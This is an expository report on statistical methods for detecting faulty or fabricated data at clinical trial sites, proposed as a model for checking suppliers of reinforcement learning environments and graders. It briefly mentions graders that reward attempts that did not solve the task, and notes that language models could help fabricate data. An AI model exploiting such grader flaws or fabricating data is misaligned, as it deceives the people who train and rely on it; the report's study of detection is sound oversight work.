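# Central statistical monitoring of multicenter clinical trials as a model for overseeing suppliers of reinforcement learning environments

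## Trial sites, sponsors and the idea of comparing sites

Central statistical monitoring is a way to check a clinical trial's data while the trial is running. Statisticians working remotely compare the data from each hospital or clinic with the data from all the others, and look for differences too large to be explained by chance and ordinary variation. The cause may be a faulty instrument, careless staff, invented patients or something innocent. The method developed alongside an older and more expensive practice, in which staff travel to each hospital and check the reported figures against the patients' records.

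### How a multicenter trial produces data

A multicenter trial runs at more than one site under a single protocol, the document that sets out the trial's objectives, design, methods and statistics. A site, which many papers call a "center", is a hospital, clinic or practice that enrolls patients. Each site has one responsible person, the investigator, who is usually a doctor. The sponsor is the company or institution that starts the trial, arranges the funding and is responsible for the data. Many sponsors hire a contract research organization, a firm that runs trials for others, to do part of the work. ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026), the standard that drug regulators have agreed on through the International Council for Harmonisation, now groups such firms with other "service providers".

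The sponsor receives the trial's data as a database. For example, a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure and writes the reading in the patient's chart. The chart is a source record, a term that covers any original document or data, from laboratory results to the output of a wearable sensor. Someone at the site then copies the reading into the case report form, which records the same protocol-required information for every patient, and the site sends the form to the sponsor. The sponsor's statisticians see the reading, but they seldom see the chart and do not see the patient or the blood pressure cuff.

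The database has a fixed structure, which Venet, Doffagne and colleagues (2012) describe as a hierarchy in *A statistical approach to central monitoring of data quality in clinical trials*. Items sit on a page of the form, pages belong to a visit, visits to a patient, patients to an investigator, investigators to a site, and sites to a country and a region. Errors can enter at any level. A typing error affects one item, an invented patient affects a whole series of visits, and a bad batch of equipment can affect the readings of half a country. Most large trials also randomize patients, which means assigning them to treatments by chance. This adds to the known structure, because before treatment begins, the treatment groups at every site should differ only by chance.

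### Source data verification

Sponsors have traditionally checked this chain by sending representatives, called monitors, to each site. Monitors carry out source data verification, which means comparing the case report form with the patient's original records. In a survey that Venet and colleagues cite, more than 80% of trials included such visits, at both companies and academic groups. Drug and device companies typically visited the sites of a major trial every four to eight weeks, according to *Oversight of Clinical Investigations*, a 2013 guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They did so partly because they believed the FDA preferred frequent visits with every figure verified. On-site monitoring can take up to 30% of the budget of a large international trial.

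Source data verification checks whether two records agree, so it catches copying errors but misses anything that went wrong before anyone wrote the first record. If a blood pressure cuff reads ten points too high, the nurse writes down the wrong number, the form repeats it, and a monitor who compares the two finds a match. The monitor also finds a match if the nurse never took the reading and made the number up. Verifying every figure instead of a sample does not solve this problem. A sharp monitor may still suspect a problem, but in the second European Stroke Prevention Study, neither intensive monitoring nor an outside audit could settle a suspicion of fraud at one site. The organizers finally excluded the site because its patients' blood levels of the trial drugs did not match those at other sites.

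The argument against verification does not apply to the other uses of site visits. Monitors on site can check that patients signed consent forms, account for the trial drug, train the staff and judge how carefully people work. There is little evidence on how much visits improve the data. One breast cancer trial randomly assigned its sites to systematic visits or to none, and found no difference in data quality between sites that had received an opening visit and sites that had not. However, the study stopped early and left its research question partly unanswered.

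### Four classes of data error

Venet and colleagues sort data errors into four classes, roughly in order of how much intent lies behind them.

The first class of errors is entirely unintentional, and the standard example is an imprecise or miscalibrated instrument. Such errors shift the whole distribution of a measurement or widen its spread. In one trial, the average of one variable at several sites in a single country differed from the average everywhere else. Monitors investigated and found that all of these sites used equipment from the same miscalibrated lot. Source data verification would not have flagged an accurately copied reading from any of those machines.

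The second class is carelessness. People miscopy figures from the chart to the form or from the form to the database, and they leave fields blank. Copying errors can be hard to find, but they hardly affect the result if they are rare and fall evenly on the treatment groups. Missing data can do more harm, because patients with gaps in their records are seldom a random sample of all patients. But gaps are easy to count, so a site with far too many or far too few stands out.

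The third class is fabrication, in which someone invents data. Often the invention is small, such as when a staff member fills in a measurement missed at a visit with a plausible value between the neighboring ones. In extreme cases, investigators have made up entire patients, or taken them from a database of real people who never entered the trial. Invented values tend to vary less than real ones.

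The fourth class is falsification toward a goal, where someone changes real data to make a patient eligible or a treatment look effective. In a mild example from a psychiatric trial, patients had to score below 20 on a rating scale to enter the randomized stage. The planners had expected about half to qualify, but two thirds did. Venet and colleagues concluded that investigators had tended to report lower scores when a low score let the patient in. Their evidence came from comparing the scores recorded at first entry with those recorded just before randomization, not from comparing sites.

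In *The role of biostatistics in the prevention, detection and treatment of fraud*, Buyse, George and colleagues (1999) use "fraud" to cover both fabrication and falsification. In the cases reported up to then, the culprits had mostly cheated on the entry criteria or invented data to fill gaps. Both are ways of satisfying a demanding protocol, so Buyse and colleagues propose simpler entry criteria and fewer data items as part of the remedy. They also hold that many instances of fraud, however reprehensible, have a negligible effect on a trial's scientific conclusions. Fraud still calls for a different response from error. Once fraud is proved, correcting or discarding the bad figures may not be enough, and the validity of the whole trial can come into question.

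Statisticians can seldom tell from the data alone what kind of cause is behind a pattern. A low average may come from a faulty scale, a doctor eager to enroll patients, or a neighborhood of unusually healthy people. They therefore call a site that stands out "atypical" and leave the cause to later investigation.

### Why sites are comparable

Central statistical monitoring assumes that sites are comparable because they follow the same protocol and record data on the same form. If every site measures the same things in the same way on patients who meet the same criteria, the other sites together provide a standard for judging any one of them. The statistician compares the distribution of each variable at each site with its distribution at all the other sites. This can reveal a site with unusual blood pressure readings even if nobody knows any patient's true blood pressure. In a randomized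 trial, the statistician can also compare the treatment's effect across sites, because a treatment that works should work about equally well everywhere.

Buyse and colleagues add a second premise, that people find it hard to invent plausible data, especially when many variables have to be consistent with one another. Anyone can make up a believable body weight, but it is much harder to make up a weight, a pulse, a set of laboratory values and a series of visit dates that fit together as they do in real patients, and then to do it again for the next thirty patients.

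Almost any item in the database may therefore reveal a problem, including items that nobody thought important. Key risk indicators, by contrast, are measures that the sponsor picks in advance, such as the rate of reported side effects or the share of overdue forms. Testing every item is less specific than tracking these indicators, each of which reflects a known concern, but it can detect problems that nobody foresaw.

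The comparison works only under certain conditions. It has to allow for differences that are no one's fault, such as the different heights and weights of patients in Asia, Europe and North America. Each site needs enough patients for its pattern to show, which rules out many sites early in a trial and some small ones throughout. Most of the data also have to be sound, because each site is judged only against the others. In the trial with the miscalibrated equipment, so many sites had the same fault that no single site's result was very striking. The statisticians noticed the problem only because the odd sites were clustered in one country.

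### From statisticians' proposal to international guideline

Statisticians proposed comparing sites with one another more than a decade before regulators took up the idea. In 1999 Buyse and colleagues complained that their profession had reacted very little to well-publicized fraud cases, and called the cost-effectiveness of verifying up to 100% of case records highly debatable. The official standard, the ICH guideline E6, favored site visits. Its first version, completed in 1996 when trials ran largely on paper, allowed sponsors to reduce visits but accepted central monitoring as the sole method only in exceptional circumstances.

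American and European regulators both addressed trial monitoring in 2013. In guidance issued that August, the FDA encouraged sponsors to make greater use of centralized monitoring, which it defined as any evaluation that the sponsor's people carry out away from the sites. This is broader than central statistical monitoring and includes tasks such as chasing late forms and reading scanned consent pages. But the FDA's examples also included checks for unusual distributions within and between sites, such as too little variance, and it cited both the 1999 paper and the one by Venet and colleagues.

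The agency also pointed to a review of monitoring visits in a large HIV trial in Africa, where monitors had recorded 268 findings. Of these, 76 were also visible in the central database, another 179 would have been visible with the right central checks, and only 13 needed a visit. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because two thirds of the findings would have been visible only with checks that were not in place, and the review covered central checks of every kind in a single trial. The FDA conceded that few data supported any monitoring method over another, including visits.

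The European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on risk based quality management in clinical trials* followed on 18 November 2013 and was more tentative about statistics. The agency saw "potential to develop" central monitoring systems with statistical methods, which could direct visits to the sites and issues that most needed them. One of its examples of a warning sign was a site in a hypertension trial whose blood pressure readings favor one digit.

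ICH's member regulators adopted the first substantial revision of the guideline, E6(R2), on 9 November 2016, and the FDA published the American edition, *E6(R2) Good Clinical Practice*, in March 2018. The main reason for the change was that electronic records had made centralized monitoring useful in a broader range of trials than the original text suggested, according to Pharmaceutical Outsourcing's *The Impact of ICH GCP E6 Guideline R2 Revisions*. The regulators adopted the next revision, E6(R3), on 6 January 2025. It took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2025, according to *The ICH E6(R3) Guideline* (Kim and Livornese, 2025). The FDA published its own version on 9 September 2025 without a binding compliance date, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The regulators adopted a second annex, on decentralized trials and trials within ordinary care, on 3 June 2026, and ICH merged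 the parts into one document on 16 June.

ICH's new text goes well beyond the 1996 version on centralized monitoring. It defines centralized monitoring as a timely evaluation of accumulated data by the sponsor's qualified and trained staff, and states that it can complement site monitoring, reduce it, or "be used on its own". Analyzing the pooled data can help identify problems at one site or across the trial, including "potentially unreliable data". ICH also asks monitors to look for an unexpected lack of variability, to examine the range, consistency and variability of data within and across sites, and to identify possible manipulation. Centralized monitoring, once an exception, is now an ordinary option, though the sponsor still chooses the statistical methods.

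Outsiders can learn little about how sponsors use that freedom. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* (Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten years of literature and found 24 papers that met its criteria. According to the review, sponsors do not routinely report what their checks find, and early programs relied mainly on key risk indicators.

### Environments, tasks, graders and suppliers

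AI developers have recently become large buyers of outside work whose quality is similarly hard to check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives scores, and training adjusts the model to favor the attempts that scored well. The environment is the software in which the model works, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. A task consists of an instruction and a grader, which is the program, test suite or judging model that scores the attempt. A supplier is an outside firm that builds environments, tasks or graders for a developer. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this trade for the research group Epoch AI, found both specialized startups and older data-labeling firms among the suppliers. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000 each. The interviewees worried most about graders that give a high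 score to an attempt that did not solve the task, and they described quality control over a growing workforce of task writers as the hard part of the business. Like a trial sponsor, a developer receives work from many outside parties and cannot fully inspect it. This report examines whether comparing those parties with one another can make up for some of the inspection that the developer cannot do.

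## The statistical tests and the traces that bad data leave

For every test in the battery, the statistician computes a number for one site and compares it with the same number for the other sites together. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large if the site were like the rest. At a cutoff of 0.05, about one honest site in twenty looks odd by luck, so a single small p-value means little in a trial with a hundred sites. The tests use different numbers, so they can reveal different faults. Nearly every fault produces a signal that could also have an innocent cause.

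### Averages

The simplest test takes one variable, such as systolic blood pressure, and compares its mean at one site with its mean at the others. Suppose 50 patients at one site average 138, while patients at the other sites average 132 with a standard deviation of 15. The standard error of a mean of 50 patients is 15/√50, or about 2.1. The 6-point gap is about 2.8 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.005.

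A miscalibrated cuff or staff who misunderstand a rating scale could cause such a gap. Fneish, Ellenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Application of Statistical Methods for Central Statistical Monitoring*, tested clinics in the German multiple sclerosis registry, where disease severity scores clearly differed between clinics. They point out that a misunderstood definition shifts a site's whole distribution without producing any single extreme value, so a check for impossible entries will miss it. However, a clinic that treats older or sicker patients shows the same shift.

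Comparing means is also a weak test for fabrication, because the average is what a fabricator is most likely to know.

### Spread between patients and within one patient

Someone who copies the average correctly may still get the spread wrong. The variance test divides the variance at site *i* (the square of its standard deviation) by the variance at all other sites:

$$F = \frac{s_i^2}{s_{-i}^2}$$

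If the site is like the rest, F should be close to 1, and how far it can differ from 1 by chance depends on the numbers of patients. Many statisticians prefer Levene's version of the test, which uses each patient's absolute distance from the mean and is less affected when the data don't follow a bell curve.

A well-known example compares treatment groups instead of sites. The medical journal BMJ asked for the raw data from a trial of a diet rich in fruit and vegetables in 831 heart patients after its referees doubted the trial. In *Are these data real?* (2005), Al-Marzouki, Evans and colleagues compared the two groups before treatment, when they should differ only by chance. The mean heights, 165.1 and 165.3 cm, did not differ significantly (p = 0.61). But the standard deviations were 6.9 and 3.9 cm, so one variance was about three times the other, and Levene's test gave a p-value of about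 10⁻¹⁶. Across 22 variables, 16 variances and 10 means differed significantly, when chance would produce about one of each. The same tests found no significant differences among 838 patients from a drug trial that nobody had questioned, though only five variables were available. Al-Marzouki and colleagues concluded that someone had fabricated or falsified the diet data. They also considered whether the data were genuine but the randomization had been corrupted. However, steering certain patients into one group should shift the means, and several variables differed only in variance.

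Hujoel and Hujoel (2026), in *Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials*, propose using differences in variance between treatment groups as a warning sign for whole trials. They cite evidence that such differences are usually small and not significant in properly conducted trials, and note that an unusual variance helped uncover cases of misconduct that led to more than 200 retractions.

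When a trial measures the same patient repeatedly, the statistician can also compute the variance within patients by subtracting each patient's average from their readings and pooling the squared differences across the site. Blood pressures of 124, 131, 118 and 127 at four visits have a standard deviation of 5.5, while four readings of 120 have a standard deviation of zero.

Venet and colleagues found a site with this fault in an eye-disease trial that supported the approval of a new drug. Ophthalmologists had to record blood pressure and breathing rate at every visit. At one site, both hardly changed between visits, although each value was plausible on its own. Staff probably carried old values forward, which is common for measurements they consider unimportant.

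Low variance can have innocent causes. A nurse who rounds every blood pressure to the nearest ten will record many identical readings for a stable patient, and a clinic in a homogeneous neighborhood will have similar patients. High variance suggests an imprecise instrument or a mixture of units, such as pounds and kilograms, but the site may also treat an unusually varied population.

### Last digits

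The last digit of a measurement carries almost no medical information, which makes it useful for checking how people recorded the number. The statistician counts how many readings end in each digit and computes

$$X^2 = \sum_{d=0}^{9} \frac{(O_d - E_d)^2}{E_d}$$

where O is the observed count for digit *d* and E the expected count. If all ten digits should be equally common, E is a tenth of the readings. The result then follows a chi-square distribution with nine degrees of freedom, and a value above 16.9 has a p-value below 0.05.

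However, honest people also round their measurements. In the unquestioned drug trial, the heights in one group scored 239 on this test, a highly significant result that reflects only a preference for certain digits. The systolic pressures in the same group scored 7.6 because staff had used a device designed to prevent rounding. Al-Marzouki and colleagues therefore also tested whether the two treatment groups had the same digit pattern. In the drug trial they did, even for height (p = 0.83). In the diet trial the patterns differed significantly for 14 variables. The diet trial's cholesterol values also showed strong digit preference, which is odd for a laboratory result that nobody reads off a dial by eye.

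Comparing sites works the same way, with the other sites providing the expected pattern. In an invented example, one site reports 200 systolic pressure readings and the others together report 1,800.

| Last digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 24 | 16 | 24 | 24 | 22 | 10 | 22 | 26 | 20 | 12 |
| Other sites | 540 | 90 | 198 | 90 | 198 | 144 | 180 | 90 | 180 | 90 |
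| Expected at the site | 56.4 | 10.6 | 22.2 | 11.4 | 22.0 | 15.4 | 20.2 | 11.6 | 20.0 | 10.2 |

The site supplied a tenth of all readings, so its expected count for each digit is a tenth of that digit's total, which for zero is (24 + 540)/10 = 56.4. The zeros contribute (24 − 56.4)²/56.4 = 18.6 to the sum, the sevens 17.9 and the threes 13.9. The site's row comes to 55.7, and the row for the other sites, computed the same way, adds 6.2. The total of 61.9, again with nine degrees of freedom, has a p-value below one in a billion.

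If the statistician had expected all digits to be equally common, the site would have scored 13.6 and passed, while the honest sites would have failed badly. The site is suspicious because it does not round when everyone else does. Someone inventing readings might avoid zeros because they look made up, and choose threes and sevens because they look random. But the site may have an automatic monitor that displays exact values, and a telephone call could check this. The p-value also exaggerates the evidence, because it treats the 200 readings as independent when two or three nurses, each with their own habits, may have taken all of them.

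### First digits and Benford's law

Benford's law concerns the first digit of a number. In many collections of figures, the digit *d* comes first with probability

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

so about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. People who invent figures seldom know this and spread their first digits too evenly, which is why auditors use the law on financial accounts.

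Benford's law holds approximately when values span several powers of ten and have no fixed minimum or maximum. Most measurements in a trial do not meet these conditions. In the drug trial sample, heights ran from 138 to 190 cm, so all began with 1, and systolic pressures ran from 160 to 210, so all began with 1 or 2. Entry criteria narrow the range further, since a hypertension trial enrolls only people with high blood pressure. Every honest site would therefore fail a Benford test on vital signs, so the review by Fronc and colleagues is wrong, for these data, to say that a mismatch with Benford's distribution "implies a fraudulent activity".

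Benford's law could apply to laboratory values that differ a thousandfold between patients. Even there, it adds little to a comparison between sites, because data from the other sites already show how often each first digit should occur, whether or not the variable follows the law.

### Dates, gaps and adverse events

A clinic that closes on weekends should have almost no weekend visits, but someone inventing a visit "four weeks later" may forget to check the calendar. The statistician therefore compares the share of visits on Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays at each site with the share at other sites. If 4% of visits at other sites fall on these days, a site with 60 visits should have two or three such visits, and twelve would need an explanation. The explanation may be innocent, since some clinics open on Saturdays, some countries rest on Friday, and emergency patients arrive every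 day of the week.

*Efficacy and safety of moxifloxacin in community acquired pneumonia* (Kuzman, Bezlepko and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of the antibiotic in hospital patients whose organizers treated fabrication as the greatest risk to the data. They checked the dates for several patients enrolled on one day, several patients with the same pattern of follow-up visits, and many patients recruited in a short time. They also counted missing values and treated low numbers as suspicious. Real patients miss appointments and laboratories lose samples, whereas someone who makes up a record can easily fill in every field. Many missing values suggest carelessness, but a low number can also be the result of an excellent study nurse's work.

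The organizers telephoned the 14 sites with the most suspicious results, out of 253, and ten gave plausible explanations and had records available for review. The organizers excluded the other four, two of which had refused the interview, although they had not proved fraud at any of them.

Monitors should also count adverse events, the medical problems that patients have during a trial. A low rate may mean that staff do not ask about side effects or do not report them, or that the patients do not exist. In *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011) computed each site's rate of serious adverse events, adjusting for how long its patients had been in the trial. Without this adjustment, a new site would seem to have too few events because its patients had only just joined. Their program flagged a site whose data they had altered to contain too few serious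 adverse events.

In the German registry, 38% of patients at one clinic had adverse events, compared with 0 to 24% at the others. The high figure could reflect sicker patients or a looser definition of an adverse event, or the clinic might be the only one that reports properly. Fneish and colleagues also describe a problem with sites that report no events. The standard model uses the logarithm of the odds, which goes to minus infinity when the count is zero. The estimated uncertainty then becomes very large, and the test loses its power at the sites a sponsor would most like to examine. The researchers therefore tried two adjusted models that keep the estimate finite.

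### Pairs of variables

The tests so far examine one variable at a time. The correlation coefficient *r* measures how closely two variables move together. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and either extreme means a perfect straight line. Tall people tend to be heavier, and people with high systolic pressure tend to have high diastolic pressure, the lower number in the reading. A site where these relations are missing or too perfect is atypical, even if each variable looks normal.

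Desmet, Venet and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Outlying Correlation Coefficients in Multicenter Clinical Trials*, developed tests for this purpose. The chance variation of *r* depends on its true value, so they first apply Fisher's transformation:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

For a site with *n* patients, chance alone gives z a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation. The model also allows for real differences between honest sites, as described in the next section.

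In three trials with no suspicion of fraud, the sites flagged by the tests showed how easily innocent causes can produce odd correlations. One site had five patients whose blood pressures, rounded to the nearest ten, fell on just three points in a straight line, which gave a perfect correlation. Another recorded exactly 120 over 80 for 13 of its 22 patients. Whether this was rounding or something worse, it shrank the spread, so a correlation that would be normal elsewhere was surprisingly high for such uniform data. A third site had a strong correlation between height and weight because its eight patients varied so much in size. One large site, with 226 patients, had a blood pressure correlation of 0.82 against an average of 0.57, and neither rounding nor size explains it.

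A correlation describes a whole site. To test a single patient on several variables at once, statisticians use the Mahalanobis distance. If **x** is the list of the patient's values, **μ** the list of averages and **S** the table of variances and covariances (the covariance of two variables is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations), the squared distance is

$$D^2 = (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})^{T}\, \mathbf{S}^{-1}\, (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

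Dividing by **S** in this way measures each difference against the normal spread and discounts differences that usually occur together. With two variables, where z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations from the mean, it becomes

$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2r z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1 - r^2}$$

For example, suppose a group of students has a mean height of 159.5 cm (standard deviation 7.2), a mean weight of 54.5 kg (standard deviation 9.2) and a correlation of 0.43 between the two. Two of the students are 172 cm tall, but one weighs 71 kg and the other 38 kg. Their height is 1.7 standard deviations above average, and their weights are 1.8 above and 1.8 below. Checking each variable separately would flag none of these values. But D² is 4.4 for the heavier student and 10.9 for the lighter one. If the data follow a bell curve in both variables, about 11% of real students have a D² at least as high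 as the heavier student's, and only 0.4% have one at least as high as the lighter student's. Either the lighter student is dangerously underweight, or the record is invented or contains a typing error.

The same formula works for any number of variables, and a statistician can average the distances at each site to compare sites. *Central data monitoring in the multicentre randomised SafeBoosC-III trial* describes an ongoing trial that applied the formula to 31 variables and left out sites with fewer than five patients. The trial's staff used the result only to "raise a suspicion", since real differences between patient populations can also increase the distance. Fronc and colleagues describe a method for breaking a large distance down into each variable's contribution, which the distance alone does not show.

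### Values too close to the average

Data managers have always looked for outliers, which are values far from the rest. Most are typing errors or values recorded in the wrong units. Fabricated patients are more likely to be inliers, whose values lie too close to the average, because a fabricator picks unremarkable numbers to avoid questions. Ordinary data cleaning misses inliers because it doesn't query normal values.

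An inlier test doesn't work with one or two variables, because most real patients are near the average. It works with many variables because hardly anyone is average in everything. Over ten variables, a real patient's D² averages 10, and only one patient in a hundred falls below about 2.6. If someone invents ten uncorrelated measurements and puts each half a standard deviation from its mean, each one looks natural, but D² is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, which puts the invented patient closer to the average than 99% of real patients.

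Kirkwood and Hackshaw tested this by adding invented patients to a real trial. Their program detected those with values too near the average on several variables. It missed several others, either because the data did not follow the bell curve on which the program relied or because the site contained too few fakes. The detections are limited evidence that the program works, since the researchers gave these patients the property it was designed to detect. Some inliers are also real, because in a trial with thousands of patients a few people will be close to average in everything by chance, but a cluster of them at one site is harder to explain that way.

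### Duplicate and near-duplicate records

Copying a real patient avoids most of the problems with inventing one, since the copy has natural spread and correlations. To find copies, the statistician compares every pair of patients at a site and counts the values that match, or computes the distance between their records to catch slightly altered copies. If two patients have a one in twenty chance of matching on any one laboratory value, and the values are independent, their chance of matching on eight values is one in 26 billion. A site with 60 patients has 1,770 pairs, so an accidental match on all eight values is practically impossible there.

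The calculation fails when values are coarse or related to one another. For example, two patients can easily share a blood pressure of 120 over 80. The sponsor should first rule out clerical causes, such as a patient who enrolled twice or a form that the software saved under two numbers. Kuzman and colleagues tested for obvious similarities in laboratory values, which is sensible because laboratories report precise figures that rarely coincide.

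### How well people invent data

Most of these tests rely on the premise of Buyse and colleagues that people find it hard to invent plausible data. Venet and colleagues likewise call humans "poor random number generators". Fabricators avoid extreme values, so the spread shrinks, and they work on one column at a time, so they lose track of how the columns relate. They also forget constraints that real data meet automatically, such as having no visits on days when the clinic is closed and no blood result dated before its sample.

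An experiment in Iran tested the claim about correlations. Researchers gave 34 members of medical faculties the means, standard deviations and correlations of two real data sets. They asked each person to invent 40 patients by hand within a week, reproducing those statistics as if attempting fraud. The first data set contained the heights and weights of the students in the example above, which had a correlation of 0.43. The second contained the gestational ages and birth weights of 637 newborn boys, which were almost uncorrelated.

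The volunteers did poorly. For height and weight, the invented correlations ranged from about −0.1 to nearly 1, and 18 of the 34 exceeded 0.70. For the newborns, 13 exceeded 0.70 even though the volunteers knew there was practically no relation to imitate. So people who invent data sometimes lose correlations, but more often they exaggerate them, perhaps because they remember that tall people are heavier and forget how many exceptions there are.

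Desmet and colleagues later used the invented heights and weights to measure how well their tests work. For each volunteer, they built 100 artificial trials, each with 19 simulated honest sites and one site using the volunteer's invented data. The correlation test alone caught half of the 34 fabricators more than 90% of the time. It was less reliable for those whose invented data had a correlation close to the real one. Adding two tests of means and two of variances raised the number caught at that rate to 31, according to a separate analysis that they describe as a personal communication.

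The improvement strongly supports running several simple tests together, even on only two variables. Detection rates would probably be lower in real trials. The 19 honest sites all came from one idealized population, so they differed only by chance, whereas real sites differ in many ways. The volunteers also worked by hand, while a fabricator today can use software, including language models. A later section discusses this problem.

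### Machine-learning detectors

The tests above require someone to decide in advance what to compute. Machine-learning outlier detectors instead take a whole table of data and score each record by how unusual it is. The isolation forest, for instance, repeatedly splits the data at random points. Records in dense regions take many splits to separate, so a record that ends up alone after only a few is scored as unusual.

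In *Do Ensembling and Meta-Learning Improve Outlier Detection in Randomized Controlled Trials?*, Nelson, Ranisau and Petch (2023) compared six such detectors on 838 data sets from seven large trials with 77,001 patients. They labeled a record irregular if it had been changed between an early copy of the database and the final one. They then measured the probability that each detector scores an irregular record higher than a regular one, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

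The isolation forest did best overall, with averages between 0.57 and 0.68 depending on the trial. It beat guessing on 60% of the data sets but was the best of the six detectors on only 21%, and nobody can know beforehand which detector will suit a new data set. A more complex method that learned from other trials which detectors to use did no better. Averaging the scores of all six detectors worked as well as the isolation forest.

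These results are modest and concern a different problem from the one in this section. The labels mark records that people had already corrected, mostly for ordinary errors. If a detector had flagged an invented patient whom everyone had missed, the study would have counted that as a false positive. An isolation forest is also poorly suited to finding inliers, since records near the average lie in the densest part of the data. And the study scored records individually, although fraud at a site may show only in the pattern across its records. Nelson and colleagues do cite a 2022 pilot study, with two of the same authors, in which machine learning identified irregular sites that traditional statistics had missed.

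Detectors trained on labeled examples of fraud perform better. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* reports near-perfect accuracy in separating genetic measurements of 100 real tumor samples from 50 fakes, partly by using the frequencies of digits. But the researchers made the fakes themselves with three known computer methods. A trial sponsor rarely has confirmed fakes to train a detector on, and is even less likely to have fakes made by the method the next fabricator will use. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, a review from July 2026, concludes that algorithms still largely fail to detect fabricated patient data, because the data can be statistically plausible and contain no obvious anomaly.

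## Allowing for honest differences between sites

Most of the tests so far treat honest sites as if they differed only by chance. Sites also differ in their patients and routines, so these tests flag far too many of them. Statisticians have built models that first estimate how much honest sites differ and then flag sites outside that range.

### Why a plain t-test flags honest sites

Suppose ten honest sites have 50 patients each. Within a site, patients vary around the site's true average with a variance of 4, and the true averages vary between sites with a variance of 1. *Performance of four centralized statistical monitoring methods for early detection* (Niangoran, Journot and colleagues, 2023) used these values in a simulation described below.

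Student's t-test compares the average of one site's 50 patients with the average of the other 450, as if all 500 were independent draws from one population. The variance it works with is about 4.8, slightly above 4 because the differences between the other nine sites are mixed in. The standard error of the gap between the two averages is then

$$\sqrt{4.8\left(\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{450}\right)} \approx 0.33$$

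At the 5% level, the test flags any site that differs from the others by more than 1.96 × 0.33, or 0.64.

Honest sites differ by much more than this. A site's observed average has a variance of 1 + 4/50 = 1.08, where the 1 comes from real differences between sites and the 0.08 from chance in which patients enrolled. The average of the other nine sites has a variance of 1.08/9 = 0.12. The gap between the two averages therefore has a variance of 1.20 and a standard deviation of 1.10, so the cutoff of 0.64 is only 0.58 standard deviations from zero. On a bell curve, the test flags about 56% of honest sites instead of the intended 5%.

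Collecting more data makes this worse. With 500 patients per site, the cutoff shrinks to 0.20 while the sites' true differences stay the same, so the test flags about 85% of honest sites. These differences are real, but a sponsor has no reason to investigate most of them.

The method that Fneish and colleagues applied to the German registry has a similar weakness. It compares each clinic with the average of all clinics and corrects for the number of comparisons, but has no term for ordinary variation between clinics. The researchers concede that it may flag more sites than necessary, particularly in large trials. They also describe a workaround, which is to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then check whether a site's confidence interval stays within that margin. This works if somebody knows enough about each variable to set its margin, but nobody is likely to do that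 for the hundreds of variables in a trial database.

### The mixed-effects model

Desmet, Venet and colleagues (2014) estimate the ordinary variation from the trial itself, in *Linear mixed-effects models for central statistical monitoring of multicenter clinical trials*. They write the value for patient *j* at site *i* as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here μ is the overall average, γ the site's own deviation from it and ε the patient's deviation from the site's average. Both deviations follow bell curves, with variances σ_c² (the between-site variance) and σ_r² (the residual variance). The statistician fits the model to the data from all sites and then computes for each site

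$$U_i = \frac{\bar{y}_i - \hat{\mu}}{\sqrt{\hat{\sigma}_c^2 + \hat{\sigma}_r^2/N_i}}$$

where N is the number of patients at the site and the hats mark estimates. If the site is like the rest, U follows a standard bell curve, which gives the p-value. In the example, the denominator is √1.08 = 1.04, so the model flags a site only if its average lies at least 2.04 from the overall average. That is more than three times the t-test's cutoff, and only about 5% of honest sites exceed it.

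The higher cutoff also makes real faults harder to detect. Adding patients shrinks the residual term in the denominator but not the between-site variance, so there is a limit to how small a fault the model can find. In one trial, patients' heights had a standard deviation of 9.48 cm within sites, and the sites' true averages had a standard deviation of 3.55 cm. A site with 10 patients would have to differ from the overall average by 9.1 cm before the model flagged it, and a site with 50 patients by 7.4 cm. Even with unlimited patients, the difference would have to be 7.0 cm, so a measuring rod that reads 3 cm too high would usually go undetected.

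The model worked well on a larger fault. In an international trial with 218 sites, a badly calibrated batch of thermometers gave low readings in one country. The model flagged 10 of that country's 12 sites and 2 of the other 206.

A tiny p-value can still have an innocent cause. In a heart trial with 235 sites, two sites had unusual values for the QT interval, a part of the heart's electrical cycle, with p-values of about one in a million. Desmet and colleagues report that a difference in patient populations explained the values. The model allows for the usual range of honest differences, but a site with exceptional patients will still fall outside that range.

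### Yes-or-no variables

Many items in a trial database have only two possible values, such as whether a patient had a certain side effect or whether a field is blank. If every patient had the same probability μ of the event, the number of events among a site's *n* patients would follow the binomial distribution, with variance nμ(1 − μ). But the probability itself differs between honest sites. In *Use of the beta-binomial model for central statistical monitoring*, Desmet, Venet and colleagues (2016) let each site draw its own probability from a distribution around μ, which raises the variance of the count to

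$$n\mu(1-\mu)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

The parameter ρ measures how alike two patients at the same site are, and it is usually between 0.01 and 0.05. Even such small values matter at large sites, because the formula multiplies ρ by the number of patients. With ρ at 0.02, the variance is twice the binomial value at a site with 50 patients and five times it at a site with 200.

In a simulated example with 50 patients per site and ρ set to 0.02, 48 typical sites had an event probability of 30% and two atypical sites had 60%. The fitted model flagged sites with 5 or fewer events or 27 or more, which would catch most sites with the 60% probability. A plain binomial test against 30% would flag sites with 8 or fewer events or 23 or more, including more than one in ten typical sites.

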